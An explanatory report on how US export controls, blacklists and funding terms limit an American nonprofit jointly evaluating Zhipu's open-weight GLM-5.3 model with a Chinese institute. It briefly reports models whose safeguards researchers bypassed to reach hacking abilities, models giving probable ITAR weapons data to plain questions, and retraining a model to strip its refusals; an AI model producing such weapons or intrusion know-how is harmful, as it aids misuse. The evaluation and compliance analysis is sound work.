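# US Legal and Political Limits on Evaluating AI Models with Chinese Organisations

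## What a joint test of a public AI model involves and which US rules touch it

Several Chinese companies publish AI models that anyone can download, and American researchers test them. US law does little to restrict a private American organisation that does this alone. If it works with a Chinese organisation, the two will want to send each other software, explain how their tests work, and share computers and perhaps money, and each of these activities can fall under a different US rule. The rules include export controls, blacklists, bans on Chinese AI in government, and terms that come with federal grants. A project can also attract hostile attention in Congress without breaking any law.

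### Open-weight models and evaluation

The AI model behind a chatbot consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer tunes in training. Many companies keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and let customers send questions over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The user needs powerful hardware but no account with the developer, and the developer does not see what the user does.

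Zhipu, a Beijing company that uses the name Z.ai abroad, makes a series of such models called GLM. The company grew out of a research group in Tsinghua University's computer science department, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026). As of early December 2026, its newest open-weight model is GLM-5.3, whose weights came out on 28 August. The terms let users run the model on their own machines, train it further and use it commercially, according to a report on the Chinese technology site IT Home, IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Only an organisation with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that wants to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service must go through a security review. Zhipu spent two extra weeks on safety assessment before the release because of the model's skill in cybersecurity. The files are on Hugging Face,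 an American site for sharing models, where Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* page gives commands for running them.

A successor, GLM-5.4, is out but is not yet open-weight. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, tried it through a paid subscription on 23 November and quoted Zhipu's plan to release the weights after "necessary safety hardening". IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026) reported that Zhipu opened a general paid interface to the model on 2 December. Testing GLM-5.4 today would therefore mean holding an account with Zhipu, a company on a US export blacklist, and sending it the test questions, neither of which is required to test GLM-5.3.

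Evaluation means structured testing of what a model can do and how safely it behaves. The evaluator writes or borrows a set of tasks, runs a program that feeds them to the model and records the answers, then scores the answers against a key or with human judges. A capability test might check whether the model can find a security flaw in software, while a safety test might check whether it refuses to help make a poison. Having the model's weights helps with both kinds of test, because the evaluator can repeat a test months later on exactly the same model, or retrain the model to remove its refusals and see what a determined misuser would get.

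Evaluators often keep their best questions secret because a question that leaks onto the internet may end up in the next model's training data, and a right answer then proves very little. So even when the model is entirely public, some of the test materials (questions, tasks, software and unpublished methods) usually are not. Much of the legal difficulty in a joint test comes from these non-public materials.

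### Who does the testing

The US government's testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. It has tested Chinese models. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), three researchers on Chinese AI policy, write in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the American and British institutes test for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, among other things. The Energy Department's national laboratories also evaluate models, as do universities and nonprofits such as METR. Developers test their own models before release, and firms such as Artificial Analysis publish rankings that developers like to cite. Zhipu, for example, advertised GLM-5.3 with a score of 60 on Artificial Analysis's index, which at the time tied it with Kimi K3 as the best open model.

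The American party's legal duties depend on what kind of organisation it is. A government office must follow bans on Chinese AI in government, a national laboratory must follow Energy Department policies, and a university must follow the rules of every agency that funds it. A privately funded nonprofit has the fewest such duties, which makes it a useful test case because the laws that still apply to it are mostly those that apply to everyone.

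China has no single agency to match CAISI. Its official counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in Paris in February 2025 and which, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* quotes from its website, describes itself as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with similar bodies abroad. It is a network of existing institutions. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), names eight founders:

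- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences, through its Institute of Automation
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the China Center for Information Industry Development
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology

Singer and colleagues found that in mid-2025 the Beijing academy, the Shanghai laboratory and the communications academy, all members of the association, tested models, but the association itself did not. Their tests ranged from checking for output that the Chinese government considers harmful to the national image to checking whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. The quality of the tests was sometimes hard to judge from outside. Tsinghua has since become more visible in this work. At a CnAISDA meeting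 in Shanghai in July 2026, the computer scientist Andrew Yao presented Tsinghua's progress on safety benchmarks and automated evaluation to an audience that included conference delegates from the United States. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, a separate body under the scientist Zeng Yi, also appears to evaluate Chinese models.

CnAISDA's relationship to the government is unclear and its members differ a lot, so an American looking for a partner would have to assess each member separately. For example, the China Center for Information Industry Development is under the industry ministry, and Singer and colleagues note that one arm of it offers testing services to the military industry. An export lawyer would view a university department that publishes benchmarks quite differently, though it may share a campus with defence laboratories.

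### The running example

Suppose an American nonprofit and an institute at a Chinese university agree to test GLM-5.3 together, without Zhipu's involvement. Each side downloads the model, they divide the tasks, and each repeats some of the other's work. The scientific case for doing this is that a finding both sides reach on their own machines is harder for either country to dismiss. Yao argued at the Shanghai meeting that trust in AI safety comes from open methods, shared standards and evaluations that others can reproduce.

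The project involves seven exchanges:

1. Downloading the weights. Both sides fetch the same files from a public site.
2. Sending test questions and software. The nonprofit sends the institute its tasks and its scoring program, parts of which it has never published.
3. Explaining unpublished methods. On a video call, the nonprofit's engineers describe how they get the model to perform at its best on hacking tasks.
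4. Exchanging results. The two sides swap scores and full records of the model's answers, some of which may contain working attack code.
5. Giving access to computers. The institute is short of chips, so its researchers log in to machines that the nonprofit owns or rents.
6. Working with Chinese staff. A researcher from the institute spends six months in the nonprofit's American office.
7. Paying or being paid. The nonprofit covers part of the institute's costs, or the institute pays the nonprofit for its time.

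### How the export rules work

Most of these exchanges raise a question under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main US rules on exporting civilian and dual-use (both civilian and military) goods, software and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs them. BIS's *Part 736*, the chapter on prohibitions, lets a person go ahead without a licence unless the regulations require one.

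Under US law, emailing software to Beijing is an export, and so is explaining controlled technology to someone there. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, and in some cases to operate or repair it. If an American organisation releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies*, a guide for staff at the national laboratory, lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as ways this can happen.

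The exporter first works out whether the item is subject to the EAR. Published software and technology mostly are not, with exceptions that include some encryption software. If the item is subject to the EAR, BIS's *Part 732* lists five facts that determine what the EAR require: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do.

To find out whether it needs a licence to share its unpublished scoring program with a Chinese partner, the nonprofit first looks for the program on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code and one or more reasons for control, such as national security. It then checks a table of countries. If the table has an X for China under any of the entry's reasons, the nonprofit needs a licence unless one of the standing exceptions in the regulations applies. If the program fits no entry, it belongs to a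 residual class called EAR99, and the country table doesn't apply. The nonprofit classifies the program itself, and a mistake does not excuse failing to get a required licence. It can ask BIS for a ruling, which BIS must provide.

Even an EAR99 item can need a licence because of who will receive it or how they will use it. The BIS Entity List names foreign organisations that may not receive items subject to the EAR without a licence. The Commerce Department's guide for exporters to China, the International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Controls*, explains that this requirement generally covers EAR99 items, although some entries are narrower. A licence is also required for certain listed items if the exporter knows that they are for a Chinese military user, and for anything subject to the EAR if the exporter knows that it is for military intelligence. University partners therefore need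 checking, and Berkeley Lab directs its staff to a public database of Chinese universities' defence links before they export anything to one.

An evaluator's chances of getting a licence depend on who will use the item and for what purpose. The general policy for China, according to the International Trade Administration, is to approve items for civilian users and civilian purposes, but officials start from a presumption of refusal for weapons-related and military-intelligence uses.

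One part of the EAR applies even to items the regulations do not otherwise cover. Without a licence, Americans may not perform a service or contract that they know will support chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, certain missiles, or Chinese military intelligence. BIS tells Americans to check this rule even when their software is public. GLM-5.3's public status therefore does not by itself settle whether a test is allowed, though an ordinary safety test is far from any of these activities.

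The EAR mostly do not cover payments, because money is not an item on the control list. They do forbid financing in some cases, for example when the payer knows that the goods left the country illegally. Other payments are mainly a matter for the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which administers economic sanctions.

### Four kinds of limit

When people say that an evaluator "can't" work with a Chinese institute, they may mean any of four things, each with different consequences if ignored.

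The first is a prohibition, meaning a ban with no ordinary way to get permission. The EAR use the word more loosely, because most of their ten "general prohibitions" forbid something only until BIS licenses it. The closest equivalent in the EAR to a ban of this kind is a denial order, which cuts a named party off from US exports and which BIS sets aside only in exceptional cases. Bans on Chinese AI on government devices are also prohibitions in this sense, though some have exceptions for testing.

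A licence requirement is formally milder than a ban, because the exchange is lawful if BIS permits it. But an exporter who proceeds without a licence commits a violation and risks the same penalties whether or not BIS would have granted one.

Conditions attached to government money or employment bind only those who have accepted the money or the job. For example, Berkeley Lab staff must check whether a technology is on an Energy Department list of sensitive fields when the other party is in China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. According to the guide, this is a department mandate, not an export control requirement. A nonprofit with no Energy Department money could talk to the same Chinese scientist without the check. Breaking a condition typically means losing the grant or the job, but a false statement to a federal funder can also be a crime.

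Political pressure has no legal force, but a university may respond to it by dropping a project that its lawyers consider legal. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party can write to a university about a project or name it in a report. Singer and colleagues listed hawkish attitudes in both countries among the obstacles to American contact with CnAISDA. Political pressure can affect any of the seven exchanges, so the table below leaves it out and lists the rules an evaluator would have to check for each exchange.

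| Exchange | Rules to check | Kind of limit, if one applies |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading the weights | Bans on Chinese AI in government; EAR treatment of published software | Prohibition, for public bodies |
| Sending test questions and software | EAR: control list, Entity List, end use | Licence requirement |
| Explaining unpublished methods | EAR: technology | Licence requirement |
| Exchanging results | EAR: technology, and research meant for publication; funders' terms | Licence requirement or condition |
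| Giving access to computers | EAR: chips, software, and services by Americans | Licence requirement |
| Working with Chinese staff | EAR: deemed exports; employers' and funders' terms | Licence requirement or condition |
| Paying or being paid | Treasury sanctions; EAR limits on financing; funders' terms | Prohibition, licence requirement or condition |

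## Published models and research under US export rules

The EAR do not cover GLM-5.3's weights, because Zhipu has published them. The nonprofit in the running example can download the model, copy it and send it back to China without a licence. It can do the same with public benchmarks and released papers. Most unpublished test materials can also go to an ordinary Chinese university without a licence, but a few, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and weapons, may require one before they go to anyone in China.

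### Why public weights are outside the EAR

BIS's chapter *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (EAR) begins by covering every item in the United States, every item of American origin wherever it is, and some foreign products made with American technology or parts. Once the nonprofit downloads GLM-5.3, the copy on its machine is an item in the United States, even though a Chinese company made the model. Under this provision alone, sending that copy to Beijing would be an export subject to the EAR.

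It then excludes information and software that are "published". Unclassified technology or software counts as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include public libraries, open conferences, subscriptions that anyone can buy, and posting on a public website. Anyone can download GLM-5.3's weights from Hugging Face, so they count as published. The exclusion covers both software and technology, so it applies whichever of the two the weights are.

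The country table and the Entity List restrict only items that are subject to the EAR, and GLM-5.3 is not, so the nonprofit could give a copy to a company on the Entity List, including Zhipu. Helping the recipient could still be restricted, because the rule against Americans supporting weapons programmes or Chinese military intelligence applies even when no controlled item is transferred.

Under GLM-5.3's terms, very large companies need a security review before they offer the model as a service. This probably doesn't stop the model from counting as published, because the regulation's test is whether people may pass the information on, and the condition only limits what a few firms may do with the model. Evaluators would be in a much weaker position if a developer forbade redistribution or gave the weights only to approved researchers.

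Public benchmarks and papers are also outside the EAR because they are published. The nonprofit can email a public test set to the institute and discuss the paper that describes it. If the nonprofit's engineers also explain an unpublished technique behind the paper's results, the exclusion for published material does not cover that explanation.

The exclusion also covers only the public version of a model. If the nonprofit retrains GLM-5.3 to remove its refusals and doesn't publish the result, the new weights are subject to the EAR because they are unpublished and of American origin. Posting them online would exclude them again, though few safety researchers would want to do that.

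BIS keeps some encryption software subject to the EAR even after publication, along with files that a machine can use directly to make a gun or its frame. Evaluators will rarely deal with either, although a test program that contains its own encryption code needs checking. These exceptions show that BIS can narrow the exclusion for published material when it is worried enough about a particular kind of file. By its own terms, the chapter describes how far the government has used its legal authority over exports, not the limits of that authority.

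### When unpublished test materials count as technology

Technology in the EAR's sense can be spoken as well as written, because the statute behind the regulations covers information "in tangible or intangible form", as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes. Information that has no role in developing, producing or using an item is outside the EAR, even if it is secret.

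Many private test questions fall outside the export controls because nobody needs them to build or run a controlled item. These include history questions, mathematics problems and requests that a model should refuse. Scores are also outside the controls in most cases. An answer key can fall under them if it contains the know-how for making something on the control list.

The scoring program is subject to the EAR because it is software, whether or not it contains any technology. The control list has no entry for evaluation software as such, so the program is normally EAR99. The nonprofit could send it to an ordinary Chinese university without a licence if the university is not on the Entity List and the nonprofit knows of no forbidden use.

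Methods for drawing out a model's full ability are harder to classify. An evaluator might find a way of prompting the model, or of linking it to other software, that doubles its score on programming tasks. Such a method is arguably technology, because it is information for using an item, the model. But most technology entries on the control list are tied to listed items, and many cover only technology "required" for a listed item, meaning the part peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled performance. AI models are not currently listed. A method that makes GLM-5.3 a better programmer is therefore probably EAR99, but a prompt that contains unpublished steps for growing a listed pathogen may itself be controlled technology.

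| Unpublished material | Likely treatment under the EAR | Licence needed for an unlisted Chinese university? |
|---|---|---|
| General questions and scores | Not technology, so outside the EAR | No |
| Scoring program | Software, EAR99 | Normally no |
| Methods for drawing out general ability | Technology, EAR99 | Normally no |
| Retrained weights | Subject to the EAR, EAR99 | Normally no |
| Tasks, methods or answers with know-how for a listed item | Controlled technology | Usually yes |

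These are interpretations of general rules that BIS wrote long before chatbot testing began. The nonprofit can ask BIS to classify a program, but the regulations do not allow it to rely on the classification as a ruling that the program is subject to the EAR.

### What "intended to be published" protects

The EAR give researchers two ways to share work before it is public. The first covers material on its way to publication. The official text, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, treats manuscripts, datasets, algorithms and similar material as published when a researcher submits them intending that they be made public if accepted. The recipients may be foreign co-authors, journal reviewers, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research. If the nonprofit and the institute are writing a paper together, they can exchange the draft and the dataset behind it.

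The other covers fundamental research. The EAR define this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share, and for which they have accepted no restrictions "for proprietary or national security reasons". Technology and software that arise from such research are outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish them. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication qualifies whether or not a journal accepts it.

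The fundamental research exclusion applies only if researchers are free to publish. A sponsor may check a draft for its own confidential information and briefly delay publication to protect a patent, but the exclusion does not apply if the sponsor has a general right to veto publication. Restrictions on who can take part may also rule it out. Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* tells staff that they must not have accepted citizenship-based restrictions on the research team. An American group that agreed to keep Chinese nationals off a project, perhaps to reassure a funder, could therefore lose the exclusion.

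The fundamental research exclusion covers a project's results but not controlled technology brought in to carry it out. If the nonprofit already owns a controlled hacking tool, using it in an open research project does not remove the export controls on it. The University of California Office of the President warns its staff that they may need a licence even in fundamental research if a confidentiality agreement covers controlled information, or if the work is really a service that involves access to controlled technology. If the institute pays the nonprofit to run tests, their contract could look more like a service than research.

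Evaluators keep their best questions secret, so those questions don't qualify for the EAR's exclusion for published material. Any technology or software in research results becomes subject to the EAR once researchers decide to keep those results restricted or proprietary. If the nonprofit publishes a hundred sample tasks and holds back nine hundred, the published tasks are outside the EAR, but the rest must go through the ordinary classification.

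The regulation sets no deadline for publication, so a plan to release everything when the test ends looks safe if either side remains free to publish earlier. A promise to keep the questions secret indefinitely looks unsafe. An agreement to hold questions back for a year, so that they don't leak into training data, is less clear. The definition of fundamental research mentions only proprietary and national security restrictions, and preserving the value of an exam is not obviously either. A lawyer could argue that the work still qualifies as fundamental research, but a cautious one would treat the questions as subject to the EAR until their release. This adds almost no burden for ordinary questions, since they need no licence anyway.

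Safety reviews raise a similar problem, because a researcher may want a paper checked for dangerous detail before publication. If researchers voluntarily submit their work to US government review, it counts as intended for publication when they release it in line with that review. The regulation has no matching provision for a nonprofit that asks a private safety panel for permission to publish.

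### Cyber tests

In a cyber test, a model tries to find security flaws and often to write code that exploits them. BIS added the control-list entries relevant to these tests in an October 2021 rule. Entry 4D004 covers software specially designed to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software", which is roughly software that evades a computer's monitoring or defeats its protections to take or change data or run instructions from outside. Entry 4E001 covers technology for developing intrusion software.

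The software entry is aimed at platforms that produce or launch attacks, so a lone piece of exploit code is not automatically covered. A practice program with a flaw planted for the model to find is even less likely to be covered. An automated system that lets GLM-5.3 build exploits and launch them against target machines is much more likely to be covered, and evaluators build such systems to measure the most a model can do. An unpublished explanation of how to develop the exploits may fall under the technology entry.

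Security researchers objected that early versions of these controls would stop them from warning foreign companies about flaws, so the technology entry does not cover "vulnerability disclosure" or the exchange of information needed to respond to an attack. A licence exception for cybersecurity items permits more, but in China it excludes most government users, which might include state laboratories. For private users there, it mainly allows disclosure and incident response.

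Disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them. If GLM-5.3 finds a flaw in a Chinese company's software, the nonprofit can tell the company. Sending the working exploit to the institute so that the two sides can compare scores is not disclosure, because the institute has no part in the repair. The safest cyber tests use flaws and exploits that are already public.

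### Biological and chemical tests

The law on biological tests has caused problems even for evaluators who work only with allies. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, point out that the EAR control proprietary information about producing pathogens such as Nipah virus and toxins such as ricin. An evaluation can generate such information in the tester's prompts, the model's answers and the final report. Confidential test results generally do not count as published, even when the model learned everything from public sources.

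The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) often require no licence to share biological technology with many allied countries. This treatment is based on membership of the Australia Group, whose 43 members coordinate controls on chemical and biological weapons materials. Bloomfield and colleagues worry that Canadian and British experts in American offices could still trigger the rules, and that a licence takes a month or more when a developer has only weeks for testing. The Chinese institute is in a worse position than those experts because China is not a member of the group.

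The rules also ban Americans from providing services they know "may assist or benefit" the design or production of biological weapons. Read literally, the ban might cover a tester who gets a model to describe how to modify a pathogen. Bloomfield and colleagues think it should not, since a good-faith test is meant to prevent misuse, and they asked BIS to confirm this in writing. Their concern that the rules discourage testing is reasonable. Even OpenAI, which has ample legal resources, told the White House in October 2025 that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing".

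Their proposed remedy, a standing exception for approved organisations, would do little for a joint test with China because its conditions might limit it to foreign experts from "specified low-risk jurisdictions". They want the same approach for chemical, radiological and nuclear tests, which developers usually run alongside biological ones. Chemical tests raise the same issue as biological ones because export rules don't restrict a question from a published textbook but may restrict an unpublished production route for a controlled chemical.

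### Military and nuclear content

Some information falls outside the EAR only because another department controls it. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and the "technical data" needed to design, make or operate them. A test of whether a model can help guide a missile may involve such data. According to JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*, whether a dataset counts as technical data depends on its content, not its file type, and it may count if it reflects the performance of listed weapons or encodes targeting parameters.

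ITAR is stricter than the EAR. It requires permission for virtually any export of technical data, and the State Department's policy is to refuse permission for China. Its exclusion for public information is also narrower, because it depends on particular channels such as bookshops, public libraries and fundamental research at universities. A website post that clearly counts as published under the EAR may not qualify, and a nonprofit that is not a university cannot assume that the exclusion covers its research. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that even informally discussing with a foreigner how a model could help weaponise anthrax might be a controlled export.

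The Energy Department's Part 810 rules control technology for producing special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium. These rules, too, exclude public information and fundamental research. American evaluators have less freedom to run joint tests on nuclear weapon design than on any other subject. The government interprets the Atomic Energy Act as making information about weapon design classified from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out, until officials declassify it. The EAR's exclusion for published material covers only unclassified technology, so it doesn't apply to this information.

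### The rise and fall of the control on model weights

The control list had an entry for AI model weights for nearly two years. BIS created the entry, ECCN 4E091, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The entry covered the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers do not publish the weights.

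Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes a control on the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country, and BIS would have presumed against granting one. The law firm King & Spalding noted that the control excluded open-weight models and closed models below the threshold, but covered weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with American technology or equipment. A Chinese company's closed model could therefore have come under US control, but not if the company had published the weights.

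In May 2025, days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration's head of BIS told officials not to enforce it, as Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reported. A year later, the rule was still legally in effect and Commerce had not taken the steps needed to rescind it, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) by GAO, Congress's audit office. Many people had thought the rule was repealed. One version of the department's press release "announced" a rescission, while the other only "initiated" one.

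On 19 November 2026, BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mostly about chips and data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists ECCN 4E091 among the provisions the rule removes, so neither open nor closed model weights now have their own ECCN. The change took effect immediately, although BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

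The government can also control a model faster by writing directly to its developer. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including the company's foreign employees, could access its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown, the order reportedly followed a warning that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and gained access to their full hacking abilities. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

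Commerce relaxed the order for some users of Mythos on 26 June and withdrew it entirely on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quoted Lutnick's statement that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had confirmed the withdrawal. The head of BIS later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

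Mayer Brown called the legal theory novel. Commerce had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, and the letter did not identify any item that the models were needed to develop, produce or use. The letter rested on two legal powers. The first, to stop diversion to military intelligence, covers only items subject to the EAR, and published weights are not subject to it. The second, to set interim controls on emerging technology, comes from the 2018 export control statute, and its scope is less clear.

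A similar letter could in principle cover the nonprofit's unpublished materials, such as its retrained weights or its automated hacking system, and would bind the nonprofit as soon as it received the letter. The law firm Mayer Brown also suggested that BIS could list the most capable models under 0Y521, a temporary class it uses while deciding how to treat a new technology. BIS has not made this suggestion a rule.

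### Can a model's answers be controlled?

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that export controls can apply to a model's outputs whether or not its weights are controlled. The EAR and ITAR both define controlled information by what it is for, so instructions for building a radar component have the same legal status whether an engineer or a chatbot wrote them.

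The article reports an experiment by the Law Reform Institute, where Khawam and Schnabel work. The institute and an expert who used to assess such matters for the State Department asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about several categories of weapons. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category. The institute used no tricks to get around safeguards and did not build anything to check whether the answers were right. It kept the categories secret, so outsiders cannot repeat the work. The experiment makes the danger plausible but does not show how common it is.

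Just Security argues that learning mostly from public text does not necessarily exempt a model's output from export controls, because a model can combine scattered facts into something no one has published, some public material fails ITAR's narrower test for what counts as public, and a reply to one user is not publication to the world. The article does not cover open-weight models.

The institute can run GLM-5.3 on its own computers in China. No American sends it those answers, so the nonprofit exports nothing, whatever the model writes. If the nonprofit sends the institute its own record of the model's answers, however, it is plainly the exporter. It might object that anyone can download GLM-5.3 and obtain the same text. That is a good policy argument but a less certain legal one, because it is hard to call an answer available to the public if nobody has yet obtained it from the weights.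 The argument is stronger for a reply to a simple question than for one that took months of unpublished retraining to obtain.

The exclusion for fundamental research would cover the answers if both sides intended to publish all of them. However, responsible evaluators withhold dangerous answers, which are the most likely to contain controlled technology. Sharing the full archive might reveal that technology, while sharing only a score would not. Civil penalties under the export rules do not depend on intent, according to Just Security, so a nonprofit that sends the institute 100,000 unread answers could be liable if just one contains controlled technology.

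## Chinese staff, remote access and rented computing power

US law treats the release of controlled information to a Chinese colleague in the nonprofit's office as an export to China, known as a deemed export. Other rules limit the help that Americans may give to Chinese military intelligence and, since November 2026, the supply of advanced chips to data centres that serve Chinese customers on a large scale. These rules do not stop a Chinese researcher from working on an ordinary test of GLM-5.3, and they do not appear to stop the nonprofit from letting the institute use a server in the United States. They matter mostly for tests of hacking or weapons knowledge, and for partners with intelligence links.

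### What counts as a deemed export

BIS's *Part 734* limits deemed exports to technology and source code, the form in which programmers write a program. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) confirm that object code, the compiled form that a machine runs, does not count. A Chinese employee in Boston can therefore use a compiled program without a deemed export, although emailing the same program to Beijing is an ordinary export. This exclusion is of limited help to evaluators because they write much of their software in Python, which people usually share and run as source code.

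A release can happen when a foreign person inspects something, such as a file or an engineer's screen, and the inspection reveals technology or source code. It can also happen through conversation or writing. Walking past a rack of servers or looking at a chart of scores normally reveals neither technology nor source code. Anyone who hands over a password, knowing that this will release controlled material without the required permission, needs the same permission as for handing over the material itself. If a foreign colleague could open a shared folder but never does, the definition's wording suggests that no release has occurred, though the nonprofit would want access records to prove it.

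BIS treats a release to a foreign person as a release to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. In its example, a release to an Indian citizen who becomes British and keeps Indian citizenship counts as a release to the United Kingdom. By the same reasoning, a researcher born in Shanghai who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The State Department's arms rules (ITAR) are stricter. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide to export terms, explains that under ITAR a release counts as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship. The same researcher would therefore count as both Canadian and Chinese in a test involving missile data.

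The deemed-export rule exempts American citizens, permanent residents (green-card holders) and "protected persons", who include refugees and people with asylum. The rule guards against a visitor learning something controlled and taking it home, which is less of a worry with people who have settled in the country or fled another one. The definition of a protected person comes from a law against discrimination in hiring, so the exemption also avoids giving employers a reason to turn such people away. The rule treats everyone else as a foreign person, including someone who has worked in the US for ten years on temporary visas. BIS specifically mentions students, scholars and tourists.

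A deemed export can only involve material that is subject to the EAR. This excludes GLM-5.3's published weights, most ordinary test questions, and what a university teaches in a catalogue course or its teaching laboratory. Showing unpublished EAR99 material to a Chinese colleague is formally a release, but the nonprofit normally needs no licence, because it would need none to send the same material to China. The nonprofit can therefore answer most questions about staff by classifying its test materials.

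### A doctoral student in Boston and a call to Beijing

If a Chinese doctoral student on a student visa joined the nonprofit's evaluation team, the student could run GLM-5.3 on public benchmarks, read the source code of the unpublished scoring program and discuss general prompting methods with colleagues, all without a licence. The nonprofit would probably need a licence before showing the student the code of an automated attack system that falls under the control-list entry for intrusion software, or an answer key containing unpublished know-how for a listed pathogen. It would not need a licence to show either to a Chinese colleague with a green card.

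The law requires the nonprofit to keep the student away from the controlled files but does not require it to exclude the student from the project. Excluding the student would add to the burden on scientists of Chinese descent. If a funder had asked for the student to be excluded, agreeing could also weaken the nonprofit's legal position, because a project that accepts a citizenship restriction can lose its fundamental research exclusion.

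The researcher visiting from the institute for six months needs a further check because they still work for the institute. If the nonprofit knows that the visitor will send unpublished code home, it should treat the arrangement as an export to the institute, so the institute's own status also matters. Federal grants can add research-security conditions for both the visitor and the student.

Commerce can also tighten the position for one organisation overnight, as it briefly did for Anthropic's foreign employees in June 2026.

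A video call to Beijing is an ordinary export rather than a deemed export, because the listeners are outside the United States. Boston College lists video sessions, emails and cloud downloads as ways to export. Anything the nonprofit's engineers say to people in Beijing is exported to China, even if one of the listeners is British. Sharing a screen that shows source code is also an export.

The EAR do not treat sending or storing unclassified technology as an export if it is end-to-end encrypted to an approved standard and the sender does not intentionally store it in China or another country under a US arms embargo. This provision helps an organisation whose own encrypted files pass through foreign servers, but it does not cover the call, because the people in Beijing hear the words and see the screen.

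In the running example's call about hacking tasks, advice to give the model more attempts or better tools is probably EAR99, but a step-by-step explanation of an unpublished exploit may be controlled technology. A live call is riskier than a document because an engineer answering a follow-up question can drift from the first to the second before anyone reviews the answer.

### Helping military intelligence and dealing with known violations

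Section 744.6 of the EAR, the rule against helping weapons programmes or Chinese military intelligence, applies to "US persons". For this purpose, a US person is an American citizen, permanent resident, protected person or organisation, or anyone else in the United States. The Chinese doctoral student, a foreign person under the deemed-export rule, is therefore a US person under this one.

The "support" that needs a licence includes any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist Chinese military intelligence. The restriction covers almost any kind of help to a fairly narrow set of users, mainly the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of the armed forces. A civilian university does not become one merely because another department does defence research. The nonprofit can teach the institute to run a public benchmark on GLM-5.3, but it could not teach an intelligence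 unit of the People's Liberation Army to do so.

Under the EAR, "knowledge" of a circumstance includes awareness that it is highly probable, and BIS can infer it when someone deliberately avoids the facts. *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) warns exporters not to "self-blind". If the institute's staff mention that the armed forces pay for their work on hacking, the nonprofit needs to find out which part of the armed forces is paying before it continues.

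Another provision, General Prohibition 10, bars anyone who knows that an item has been or is about to be exported illegally from buying, using, storing, financing or servicing it, among other things. Suppose the institute tells the nonprofit that its Nvidia servers reached China without the necessary licence. Even though the nonprofit had no part in the shipment, it would risk committing a violation if it logged in to those servers or paid to run them. Receiving a table of scores from them is probably safe, because the scores are not the exported item, but the line between using a machine and receiving its output is not perfectly clear.

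Chips made by the Chinese company Huawei raise the same problem more often. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) reports that BIS warned in May 2025 guidance that using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips risks violating General Prohibition 10. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, BIS sees a high probability that the makers used American technology, software or machinery, which would bring the chips under US law, and it applies the rule to people of any nationality anywhere.

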